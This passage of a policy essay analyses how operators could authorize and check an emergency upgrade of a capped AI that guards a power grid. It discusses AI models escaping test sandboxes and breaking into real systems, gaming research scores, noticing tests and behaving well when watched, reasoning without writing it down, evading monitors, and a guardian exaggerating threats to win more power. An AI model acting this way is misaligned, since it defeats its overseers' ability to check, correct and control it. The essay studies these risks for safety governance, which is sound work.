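For the grid guardian, the periods would have to be much shorter. The operators might raise the cap on their own for one day. A panel of 20 people could then extend the upgrade for three days with 11 votes, for another week with 12, for a third period with 14, and for any later period with 16. If a vote failed, the guardian would return to its original cap.

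Ackerman's escalating majorities suit detention better than they suit an upgrade. Detention without the usual evidence does more harm the longer it lasts, so it makes sense for the threshold to rise over time. But much of the risk from an upgrade comes at the start, when the stronger guardian first runs and the operators most need a check. The rule is weakest then, because support for emergency measures is usually at its highest. The votes of September 2001 would have passed even Ackerman's highest threshold.

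Once an extension needs 16 votes out of 20, five members can also end it, so an attacker who bribed or threatened five people could have the defense switched off in the middle of the attack. The panel could reduce this risk by voting on a gradual return to the cap, with each step taken only if the grid remains stable, but that would also give supporters of the upgrade more chances to prolong it.

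### Decisions in minutes

None of these votes can happen when only minutes remain. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and leaders would have perhaps 20 minutes to decide. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoir *An American Life* (1990) that a president might have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen, and asked how anyone could reason at such a time.

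In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear launch. Advisers may join the call, but none of them has to agree. The officers who receive the order check codes to confirm that it came from the president, but they don't vote on whether it is wise. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. Signatures on an AI upgrade can likewise prove who approved it, but not whether those people understood what they were approving.

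With so little time, people have to make most of the judgments beforehand. Planners write the launch options in advance, and the president picks one. The Soviet Union also made part of the decision in advance. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman describes Perimeter, a system that leaders could activate in a crisis. If a small crew in a bunker then lost contact with the leaders, and sensors registered nuclear explosions, the crew could launch the missiles. Leaders who trusted this system had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because retaliation no longer depended on their survival.

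A guardian's quorum could use conditional approval in a similar way. As soon as tension rises, its members might agree that the guardian may use ten times its normal computing time if it loses two substations within an hour. They would have days to consider that rule, even if the emergency left them no time to think. But they would have to guess what the emergency will look like, and a rule that doesn't fit the actual attack would be useless or harmful.

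It also matters what happens if nobody reaches a decision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior by a model. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, this inward tripwire defaults to stopping, because the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

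For an outward tripwire, whether the guardian should grow by default depends on how much harm it could do if it were misaligned. If that harm is no worse than a blackout, even a 12% chance of a real threat could justify growing after half an hour of inconclusive checks. If the harm is five times as bad as a blackout, the guardian should probably stay capped until someone finds better evidence.

### When the guardian supplies the evidence

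Officials may know little about the threat beyond what the guardian reports after reading the logs, studying the attack program and calculating how long the grid will last. That report could be wrong even if the guardian is honest, and a misaligned guardian with a goal of growing would have a reason to exaggerate the threat.

A quorum alone doesn't solve this. The calculation for three of five assumed that members make mistakes independently. If all five read the same report, and a report that misleads one member misleads them all, the quorum approves 20% of unjustified upgrades instead of 6%, the same rate as one official.

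Anthropic recommends very high standards of proof and a careful check for tampering when AI systems might have manipulated the evidence about their own safety. Such an investigation could easily take more than three days.

The operators could check more quickly by asking the guardian for a copy of the attack program and its own repairs. Engineers who don't work with the guardian could then run the two against each other on an isolated copy of the grid's software. If the repairs held, there would be little reason to upgrade. If they failed, the engineers would know that the threat was real, but not whether the guardian could have made better repairs.

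Ackerman also wanted opposition parties to hold the majority on the committees that oversee an emergency, with access to the government's documents. A guardian's panel might similarly reserve seats for people who had opposed giving it more power and let them see the raw data.

### Anthropic's emergency clause

The closest real precedent for authorizing growth in response to a threat is in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. Anthropic committed to stop making its models more capable whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the next level, but made an exception for an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, making its AI more capable so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe unless someone stopped it. If AI could help with the defense, Anthropic said it could imagine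 "a substantial loosening of these restrictions".

This clause has several of the elements that a threat-triggered guardian needs. Anthropic keeps to a limit in ordinary times, an outside threat can justify exceeding it, and the stronger AI is supposed to help against that threat. The company would act only in consultation with governments and would present its case publicly as far as possible, but the policy gives those governments no veto. It also doesn't specify how long Anthropic could exceed its normal limits or how it would return to them.

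Anthropic rejected a looser justification in the same document. In a footnote on measuring risk, it wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models did not make such a risk acceptable in its own. It said this was to avoid a "race to the bottom", in which each company lowers its standards because others have.

Within about a year, the exception had become much broader. Anthropic rewrote it in October 2024 and kept the new wording in the May 2025 version of the policy, in a footnote to the rules on policy changes. Under this wording, the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government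 to regulate.

| | September 2023 | October 2024 to May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside event | A clearly bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | Another developer passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | A rival is close behind, or some rivals lack strong safeguards |
| Reason to go ahead | AI can help stop the threat | Anthropic would add only a little risk | Pausing alone could leave less careful developers in front |
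| Role of government | Anthropic consults it first | Anthropic urges it to regulate | Anthropic argues for industry-wide rules |
| Normal position | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Promise to delay only in two situations |

The change in the reason matters most for a guardian. In 2023, a stronger model was meant to reduce the danger, but by 2024 the argument was that a less restricted model would hardly increase it. The second reason alone could not justify letting a guardian grow, because an upgrade made only for that reason protects no one.

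In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause and put its promises about competitors into an appendix to its new policy, version 3.0. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Its promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive price or that probably caused a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

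Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or is about to have such a model can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If one competitor has found a clearly better protection at a similar price, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but may continue without delay.

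Neither promise to delay covers a reckless rival who is close behind. This situation resembles the emergency in the 2023 clause, but Anthropic no longer needs an emergency clause to proceed. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Under the old policy, the company started with strong protections and might lower them if others did not keep up. It now starts with weaker requirements for future models and will raise them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

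Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a risk report and the plans based on it. Anthropic now also requires approval of the report from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body with some oversight of the company, if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other companies would pose anyway.

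These procedures would be slow for a protective AI facing an emergency. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months and, when an outside review is necessary, asks the reviewers to comment within 30 days. The policy has no faster procedure for emergencies.

### OpenAI's clause and the case of Astra

OpenAI added a similar clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The company may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities but no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information that supports this claim.

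The conditions in OpenAI's clause are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2025 footnote, which didn't require rigorous confirmation or safeguards stronger than the rival's. But OpenAI's clause doesn't require consulting a government, and it doesn't mention using AI to defend against the threat.

OpenAI also has a fast track for risks that develop quickly. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff appointed by the company's leaders, can review a report urgently while its chair works with those leaders on an immediate response. The leaders can decide without the group, so it can't delay them, though the board can reverse their decision afterwards. In practice, one official can authorize the response, because the framework defines "leadership" as the chief executive or someone the chief executive names. In the same revision, OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority to concentrate on continuous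 testing. A guardian's operators should probably keep the drills, since people who have never practiced an authorization procedure will lose time on it in an emergency.

Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 partly tested how a company makes decisions when a model becomes more dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that, during internal tests of hacking ability, models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls that isolated them. They compromised parts of the company's own research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached Critical, its highest danger level for hacking.

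Under the framework, OpenAI will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, the company paused work selectively. OpenAI reported on 18 August that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some work on Astra continued in environments that met new security rules, but many other tasks had not yet moved there. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model two days later with stronger protections.

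The process took 27 days from the first announcement to the release. No attacker had set the deadline, and OpenAI could stop work when it needed more time. Grid operators with three days would have to make a comparable judgment in about a ninth of the time, during an attack.

### Should a rival's behavior loosen the limits?

The companies have a serious argument for taking competitors into account. If a terrorist can already get help from an unprotected model, protecting a second, equally capable model may not prevent much harm. OpenAI says that a careless release by someone else limits how much its own safeguards can reduce risk. Google DeepMind has argued that some protections are worth much less to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

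Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. The careful ones would then lose their ability to do safety research, and the world may be less safe than if they had kept going. Anthropic said in July 2026 that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), agree that the problem is real, but they also see a case for Anthropic's openness about it. If the company had kept both its promise to pause and its escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that any increase in risk was small, whether or not that was true. They think admitting the constraint is better than keeping a commitment that nobody will follow. However, they were at first rather negative about the new policy, and they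 still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), an earlier GovAI analysis, is more critical. It found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. A company that wants to lower its safeguards on these grounds has to make three judgments, all of which Williams and colleagues think are hard.

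- It must decide whether the rival's model has really passed a dangerous threshold. Anthropic was not sure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed one when it released the model in 2025, and it knows far less about other companies' models.
- It must decide whether the rival's protections are weaker. Companies keep some protections secret, and others don't show in a model's behavior.
- It must decide whether lowering its own protections would leave the total risk about the same.

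For misuse, the third judgment depends on whether criminals know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two conditions and think the last is unlikely, because models with different strengths can do more harm together. For accidents, such as bad medical advice, harm grows with the number of people using poorly protected models. The argument is weakest for loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second with the same chance nearly doubles the total to 1.99%, even if the two never interact.

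Standards could also erode without anyone making an obvious mistake. One company's defection might lead the others to lower their protections quickly, or each might accept an increase in risk that looks too small to matter. If six companies each raised the total risk by 5%, it would be 34% higher after one round and about 2.4 times as high after three. OpenAI's promise to keep its protections stronger than the other developer's should slow this erosion, but doesn't prevent it if the other developer's protections keep getting weaker.

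The companies' argument seems sound for misuse when a dangerous model is freely available and everyone knows about it, but poor for loss of control. An emergency upgrade of a guardian falls mostly under loss of control, since the main risk is a misaligned system. The operators therefore have to show that the stronger guardian would actually stop the dangerous AI elsewhere, not just that an equally dangerous one exists.

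The 2023 clause at least requires that, but the people applying it would still have to judge the rival's ability and intentions. A rogue state would probably reveal less than a commercial competitor. If two countries both had guardians, each might see the other's upgrade as a threat beyond its own ability, and a single false alarm could start a series of upgrades on both sides. A quorum that included people from both countries could perhaps stop the series early, if the governments trusted each other enough to share the evidence.

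### Bills before the US Congress

Governments could make this decision instead of the companies, and the companies increasingly say they want some version of this. Anthropic thinks independent bodies should decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. OpenAI supports government measures to help ensure that safety keeps pace with capability, and has promised concrete proposals for controlling the pace.

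Three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI were before members of Congress in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

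The bills mainly create powers to stop or slow an upgrade, because they address companies that want to move fast. A guardian would also need a quick way to get permission. If a regulator needed a month to approve a model, its power to block dangerous upgrades would also block the grid operators' only defense. An emergency provision would have to name someone who can approve an upgrade within hours, set a date for the approval to expire, and specify whether a system that operators use only on their own grid counts as a release.

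The SAFE AI Act comes closest to supplying people who could decide that quickly, since it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators who had worked with a guardian for years would need much less time to judge an upgrade than officials new to the system. The draft would also make developers liable for harm their models' unintended actions cause to third parties. That would discourage reckless upgrades, but it could make a company hesitate over a necessary one unless the law specified who is responsible for an upgrade the government approved. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would not apply before mid-2028.

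## Whether an emergency leaves time to align a stronger successor

Authorization is one of five steps that have to fit into the warning time. The operators also have to detect the threat, build the stronger guardian, align it, and let it act. If they take the steps one after another, growth arrives in time only if

$$W \ge t_{\rm detect} + t_{\rm authorize} + t_{\rm build} + t_{\rm align} + t_{\rm act},$$

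where $W$ is the warning time and each $t$ is the length of a step. Alignment is the easiest step to cut short. A half-built guardian won't run, so everyone notices that the building is unfinished, but a half-checked one may run perfectly well. In practice, alignment will probably get whatever time the other four steps leave.

### Ten years or sixty days

Two cases show how much time an emergency could leave to align a stronger successor. In one, astronomers find a dangerous asteroid ten years before it would hit Earth. In the other, an attack on the grid becomes unstoppable 60 days after its first detectable sign. The grid operators have had three days' warning so far.

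| Step | Asteroid | Attack on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 months | 10.5 days |
| Authorization | 6 months | 2 days |
| Building | 1 year | 30 days |
| Action | 7 years | 10 days |
| Left for alignment | 16 months | 7.5 days |

The durations are illustrative, but two have some basis. Two months is about how long astronomers took to rule out an impact by the asteroid 2024 YR4, and 10.5 days is the detection delay for a tripwire with good sensors and one false alarm per century.

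The asteroid's action step is long because engineers need perhaps three years to build a spacecraft and fly it there, and its push then takes years to move the asteroid far enough. By a common rule of thumb, changing an asteroid's speed along its orbit by $\Delta v$ moves it by about $3\,\Delta v\,t$ after a time $t$. With four years left, a change of 1.7 centimeters per second would shift it by the radius of the Earth. If alignment took two years longer than planned, the spacecraft would have to change the asteroid's speed by twice as much. The operators could do this by sending a heavier spacecraft or several spacecraft, though it would be expensive.

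An asteroid probably would not require a stronger guardian, though. In 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft hit the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour, without help from a superhuman AI. People may often be able to handle threats themselves when those threats develop slowly enough to allow careful alignment.

The 60-day case leaves almost no spare time. If building takes 25% longer than planned, no time remains for alignment. If the sensors supply a tenth as much information, detection alone takes 105 days, and the grid fails before it is complete. Engineers can save some time by testing partly trained versions during the 30 days of building, though later training may change what they tested. If they can meet the threat without new training, for example by giving the guardian more computing time, building takes almost no time, leaving more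 than five weeks for checks.

In Gan's numerical scenario, safety research halves the hazard every 2.9 months. At that pace, 7.5 days of work would lower a 10% chance of misalignment only to 9.4%. Lowering it to 2%, the chance with a careful upgrade, would take about 205 days, so the operators would need about 257 days' warning of the attack. Even if safety research went three times as fast, they would need about 120 days' warning, twice what they have.

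### How much warning different threats give

Warning times for asteroids vary more than the ten-year case suggests. Astronomers had eight years' warning of a possible impact by 2024 YR4, but none of the object that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, because it approached from the direction of the Sun. It was about 20 meters across and injured well over a thousand people, mostly with broken glass.

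A pandemic leaves weeks or months to respond. The World Health Organization's office in China learned of an unexplained cluster of pneumonia on 31 December 2019. The organization called COVID-19 a pandemic 71 days later, on 11 March 2020, when the virus had reached 114 countries. Because an outbreak grows exponentially, each day of checking allows more infections, even before the final deadline. If infections double every three days, they grow almost sixfold during a 7.5-day alignment check.

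The Covid-19 vaccines are a useful precedent because they took much less time to design than to check. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, 326 days after that publication. Some of the delay was manufacturing and paperwork, but a trial of whether a vaccine works also has to wait until enough participants fall ill, which researchers can't speed up by working harder. *100 Days Mission to Respond to Future Pandemic Threats* (2021), a report to the G7 governments, set a target of having safe and effective vaccines, treatments and tests within 100 days. Much of its plan is work to do before an outbreak. Even meeting that target would take too long for a threat with 60 days' warning.

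Cyberattacks vary the most in how much time they leave for a response. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that a program that spread across the internet in January 2003 doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds at first and reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The first known blackout caused by hackers cut off about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015. According to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016), the intruders had probably spent six months or more inside the power companies' networks. The operators had those months to find them, but only minutes to respond once the breakers began to open.

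The WannaCry attack came very close to the 60-day case. Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows on 14 March 2017, and WannaCry used that flaw to attack computers around the world 59 days later. Installing the patch would have protected most victims without a more capable defender.

| Threat | Example | Approximate warning |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | 2024 YR4 | 8 years |
| Asteroid | Chelyabinsk, 2013 | None |
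| Pandemic | COVID-19 | 71 days from the first report to the declaration |
| Cyberattack | Ukrainian grid, 2015 | 6 months or more |
| Cyberattack | WannaCry, 2017 | 59 days |
| Cyberattack | Slammer, 2003 | Minutes |
| Rival AI | No precedent | Perhaps months, perhaps none |

There is no past case of a rival AI to measure, but there is some evidence about how late people notice a rise in capability. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates advanced AI, concerns models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published this judgment almost four months after that date, with extensive private data and the developer's cooperation, neither of which a hostile developer would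 offer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

### Trusting a mind that nobody can predict

Aligning a successor takes more than copying the old guardian's instructions. The grid guardian may have learned to keep the power on while it could only block intruders and restart machines. A stronger system has more ways to keep the power on, including some that nobody thought to forbid, such as locking out its own operators to prevent mistakes. Engineers have to give it goals that still work with these new options and find out whether it has those goals or only behaves well while they watch. The successor also has to let them correct it later.

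They can't do this by predicting what the successor will do, because if they could predict all its repairs, they could make the repairs themselves and wouldn't need it. Fallenstein and Soares (2015) call the resulting problem *Vingean Reflection*, after Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to foresee what minds smarter than ours would do. A chess amateur can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict that the grandmaster will win. That confidence depends on knowing that the grandmaster is trying to win, and the engineers are unsure of the successor's aims.

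Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, studied whether an AI could solve the problem by proof. Their idealized agent takes an action only if it can prove, within a formal theory $T$, that the action achieves its goal. Suppose it considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. It doesn't know which actions the successor will take, but it knows the successor will have proved that each one achieves the goal.

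To approve the successor, the agent must get from "there is a proof that this works" to "this works", without seeing the proof. It needs $T$ to prove

$$\Box_T\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

for every relevant statement $\varphi$, where $\Box_T\varphi$ means that $T$ proves $\varphi$. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 why this fails. If $T$ proves the formula above for some statement, then $T$ also proves the statement itself. Let $\varphi$ be "0 = 1", and a theory that vouched for all its own proofs would prove that 0 = 1.

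The agent can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory, if the agent's own theory can prove the weaker one sound. But then each generation can prove less than its parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered several partial ways around the obstacle but regarded none as a full solution. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) later described an idealized reasoner that learns to trust its own future beliefs, although the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited time.

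Löb's theorem doesn't rule out a trustworthy successor, because today's AI systems don't choose their actions by proving theorems. But it does block the most attractive shortcut, which is to have a guardian that people already trust prove that the next one can be trusted. Engineers instead have to rely on the successor's training, its behavior and whatever they can learn from its internal workings. This evidence is statistical and takes time to collect.

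Alignment knowledge also accumulates best when capability rises gradually. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes approximate continuity, meaning that general ability will not jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. Researchers can then try their methods on each slightly stronger system and correct what goes wrong. In an emergency upgrade, computing power and research effort jump too. If operators had held a guardian at its cap for ten years and then upgraded it in a month, engineers would skip all the intermediate systems they might have learned from.

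### How long developers spend on checks

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes an alignment review that lasted only 24 hours. The company held the review, its first of this kind, before opening an early version of the model to wide internal use on 24 February. It announced the model on 7 April and released it only to selected organizations, so its staff had six weeks to observe the model at work before outsiders did.

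Other checks have taken longer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives a 28-day window for its assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Check | Time | Within 7.5 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review before wide internal use of Mythos Preview | 1 day | Yes |
| OpenAI's process for Astra, from first announcement to release | 27 days | No |
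| METR's assessment of four companies | 28 days | No |
| Anthropic's study of its models' break-ins, from disclosure to publication | 41 days | No |
| Internal use of Mythos Preview before its limited release | 42 days | No |

These periods include more than alignment work, and a company under attack would cut the writing and the meetings. But in its haste, it could miss the kind of problem that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes. During hacking tests, Claude models broke into other organizations' real systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to the open internet.

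Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents on 30 July. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which the company noticed in August while collecting material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other incident of similar severity.

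Three incidents in 141,000 runs is a rate of one in 47,000. The true tendency may be higher, because a model can break into a real company only in runs that happen to have an internet connection. If an emergency successor misbehaved at the observed rate, engineers who ran 10,000 tests would have about a 19% chance of seeing it at least once, and they would need about 141,000 tests for a 95% chance. A successor could therefore pass a week of ordinary testing and still do something disastrous when it works on the grid around the clock.

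Developers can also find a flaw and fail to remove it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the first disclosure, attributed the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both problems in earlier models. A successor whose one urgent task is to save the grid would be working under conditions in which both could recur.

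### Low risk because of low capability

In August 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

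For a guardian, this is the wrong kind of reassurance. Write the risk as

$$R = m \times h,$$

where $m$ is the chance that the system is misaligned and $h$ is the chance that, if misaligned, it could do catastrophic harm. If $m$ is 10% and $h$ is 1%, the risk is 0.1%, which most people would call low. Now suppose an upgrade raises $h$ to 50% and leaves the system's goals exactly as they were. The risk becomes 5%. The operators upgraded the guardian because they needed more capability, and in doing so they gave up the best argument that it was safe.

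METR made the same argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), where it agreed with Anthropic partly because Claude Opus 4 had limited abilities. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case for the later Claude Opus 4.6, it drew some of its confidence from the fact that the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A successor built in an emergency would have no such record of public use.

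Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in current ones. It lists the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale among the limitations of its case. The argument from experience has some force in ordinary development, where each model is a modest step from the last. It has much less force for an emergency successor when the last model anyone studied closely is the capped guardian.

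Even the claim that a system has limited abilities can rest on thin evidence. By early 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company's judgment of their abilities then depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, and METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion. A guardian's operators could run such a survey in an afternoon, so they might be tempted to rely on one in an emergency.

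### Models that suspect a test

Another difficulty is that a capable successor may notice it is being tested. AISI published findings on this in December 2026. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem.

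Test awareness could make a week of checks much less effective. Suppose that 10% of rushed successors are misaligned, that aligned ones always pass, and that a single test run exposes 80% of the misaligned ones if they behave naturally. A successor that passes then has a 2.2% chance of being misaligned, about the same as a careful upgrade in the three-policy model. But if misaligned successors consider that they might be in a test in 96% of runs, and behave well whenever they do, a run exposes only 3.2% of them. A pass then lowers the chance of misalignment from 10% to 9.7%.

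That is close to a worst case, because a model can wonder whether it is being tested and behave no differently. AISI found that models sometimes change their behavior depending on whether they are monitored, but the 96% figure alone doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 did. Repeating the test could also help. If the model's suspicion lapsed at random, 100 runs would expose about 96% of misaligned successors, but more runs would add very little if it lapsed only in situations where misbehaving would gain the model nothing.

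Operators who can't finish their checks in time might deploy the successor anyway and watch it closely, but this approach is weakening too. Developers commonly use one AI to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are eroding, some faster than AISI anticipated.

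One such property is that models have to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous limit among tested models was about six minutes. The more reasoning a successor can do without writing it down, the less a monitor can learn from reading what it writes.

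AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of the total. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. A grid operator might reasonably use monitoring as a second defense for a successor that had passed good tests, but it is a poor substitute for those tests.

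### Whether AI can do the work faster

The people most hopeful about meeting a short deadline expect AI to do much of the alignment work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says AI may have to take on more of the safety work, because if AI systems automate research and progress speeds up, people will have very little calendar time to notice and fix problems.

AI companies have already automated a good deal of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that the company's agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received in October, up from 23% in March. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks.

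In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one. The problem stands in for people supervising an AI that knows more than they do. The score is the share of the gap between the weaker model's performance and the stronger model's potential that the training closes. Two human researchers reached 23% in seven days, and the agents reached 97% after five more days. That is well within the time the 60-day attack leaves for alignment.

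A computer could score each of the agents' ideas immediately, but nobody has a comparable score for whether a new guardian would turn on its operators. Some of the agents found ways to game the score, and the agents' best method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. The result is good evidence that AI can search quickly for better training methods, but much weaker evidence that it can tell whether a particular successor is safe.

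Skeptics can accept that AI speeds up safety work and still doubt that it does so enough. At the pace of Gan's scenario, a careful upgrade needs 205 days of safety work, and the operators have 7.5, so AI would have to make the work 27 times as fast. If 5% of the work can't be sped up, that part alone takes ten days and misses the deadline. It might include waiting for outside reviewers to reach independent conclusions or watching the successor under real conditions. An optimist could answer that thousands of copies can be tested in parallel through simulated weeks. But a simulation helps only if the successor can't tell it from the real grid, and AISI's findings make that hard to count on.

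Speed also helps the attacker. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports an outside group's finding that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as last year. Suppose AI doubles the speed of everything in the 60-day case except the two days people need for authorization. The attack now gives 30 days' warning. Detection, building and action take half as long, leaving 2.75 days for alignment. Since alignment work also goes twice as fast, the operators can do as much in that time as they could in 5.5 days at the old pace, which is less than they could do in the original 7.5.

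A check on a stronger successor would have to measure whether it would try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring this in increasingly powerful AI systems. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. She thinks it is difficult to confidently bound the risk even for the next few months. If she is right, faster research would help develop better methods, but a guardian's operators would still have to use whatever methods existed on the day of the attack.

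In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research estimates how much time different levels of political will might leave for work on misalignment when the deadline comes from a competitor. With a strong international agreement, the world might slow AI development for about ten years. If the US government made its companies' lead a top priority, those companies might have one to three years. A leading company acting alone might have a lead of two to nine months to use for this work. In Plan D, the company is unwilling to use much of its lead, and the work falls to perhaps 10 to 30 concerned employees.

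The shortest lead in Greenblatt's third plan is two months, as long as the warning time of the 60-day attack. The grid operators would have only an eighth of that time for alignment. Even against a threat that is slow by the standards of cyberattacks, they would therefore be in a worse position than a company that takes the danger seriously while racing a close competitor.

In *How Do We (More) Safely Defer to AIs?* (2026), Greenblatt later argued that when people let AI systems take over the safety work, they should use systems only slightly above the minimum ability it requires, since more capable ones are harder to check. A guardian capped just above that minimum could help to align its own successor, and its operators would have had years to study it. If they had set the cap well below that minimum, they would need one upgrade to get a competent assistant and then a second to get the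 defender.

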